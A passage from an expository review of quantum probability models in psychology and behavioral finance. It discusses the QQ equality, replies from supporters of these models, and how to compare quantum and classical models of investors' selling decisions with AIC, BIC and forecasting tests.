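Models with more dimensions need not satisfy the equations, but Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that researchers should justify each additional dimension. When several states share one measured value, physicists usually explain this by a symmetry, and they can separate the states experimentally, for instance with a magnetic field. Psychologists could similarly find more specific questions that split a broad answer into its parts. The reciprocity test would then apply to those questions.

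### How supporters reply

Supporters of quantum models point out that one set of rules covers many findings that psychologists had explained separately, including order effects, the disjunction effect and the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But sharing rules matters only if it also creates shared tests. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* applies one such test, the QQ equality, to models of the fallacy because they use the same projections as the models of order effects.

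They also reply that their best prediction, the QQ equality, has no free parameter that could hide a failure, as *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* stresses. This answers the complaint that quantum models can fit anything, at least for projection models of question order. It does not answer the complaint for trading models with a fitted angle or a fitted λ, because support for the equality in opinion polls does not determine either value.

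A third reply is that general instruments solve the problem of repeated answers, as Ozawa and Khrennikov showed in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (2019). *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) reports that instruments can satisfy the QQ equality while doing so. But Fuyama and colleagues note that instruments can also violate the equality, so a researcher who adopts them without further restrictions can no longer cite it as a prediction of the theory.

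Tull and Ozawa suggest the most promising defence of quantum models, which is that they could explain the data with fewer parameters. Their general classical model needs a separate number for nearly every entry in the data. If a projection model with very few parameters explained a large body of decisions, they would regard this as compelling evidence for it, even though a classical model would always exist. The two-angle model of the trader has few enough parameters, but models of its type failed the reciprocity tests, and it is unclear how many more parameters a successful model needs.

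### A fair contest on trading data

Trading records cannot rule out every classical model, because they consist of decisions in sequence. A quantum model could still be better than prospect theory if it described investors' sales more simply or forecast them more accurately. In *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) apply a useful standard to quantum claims in biology, asking which classical alternatives remain competitive and which tests would most change a reader's confidence.

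The classical and quantum models would first have to explain the same data, such as the US household accounts that Engelberg and colleagues used. Each model would use the purchase price, the current price, the holding period and the state of the rest of the portfolio to give the probability that the investor sells each share on each day. Both should also use the same rule for turning values into probabilities, so that neither fits better only because it describes random behaviour better. A quantum model would need a rule linking λ, an angle or a belief state to the purchase price, and the researchers would have to fix the form of that rule before looking at the sales.

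Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters would be too weak as the only classical model in the comparison, since it often predicts the reverse of the disposition effect. The comparison should also include realisation utility and a model in which investors update their beliefs too little. A plain statistical curve with a jump at the purchase price would show how much of the behaviour is predictable without a theory.

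The comparison then needs a penalty for flexibility, because a model with more parameters usually fits better even if it is wrong. Two common measures, the Akaike and Bayesian criteria, start with −2 times the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the choices people made. The Akaike criterion then adds 2 for each fitted parameter, and the Bayesian criterion adds the logarithm of the number of observations for each. Lower scores are better.

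The 96 participants without news in the Portfolio game are a small example, and 48 of them played. The scores below treat the rates after a win and after a loss as exactly known.

| Model | Fitted numbers | Misfit | Akaike score | Bayesian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two informed rates | 0 | 137.8 | 137.8 | 137.8 |
| Quantum model with a fitted angle | 1 | 133.1 | 135.1 | 137.6 |
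| Classical model with half undecided and a fitted rate | 1 | 133.1 | 135.1 | 137.6 |

Fitting the angle modestly improves the Akaike score and barely improves the Bayesian one. The classical model that includes undecided people does exactly as well, so these data cannot distinguish it from the quantum model.

Counting parameters is only a rough guide, because one parameter can give a model more freedom than another, so predicting new cases is a better test. Researchers could fit each model to half the investors and forecast the sales of the other half, or fit it to the early years of the records and forecast the later ones. They should not refit the angle or λ before forecasting. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's formula for ambiguity shows that a quantum model can make numerical predictions in advance.

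Forecasting a different kind of case would be harder still. Researchers could test whether a model fitted to investors' sales of shares predicts their sales of mutual funds, where the disposition effect reverses, or whether a model fitted to portfolios in profit predicts sales from portfolios in loss, where the effect is much stronger. Prospect theory applied to one share at a time would probably fail both tests, so a quantum model could do better.

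A laboratory experiment could use the design of *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, which tests a quantum and a classical model on the same sequences of ratings. Participants would rate the prospects of the shares they own several times, in different orders, and then decide which to sell. The researchers would fit both models to the data from some of the orders and compare their predictions for the rest.
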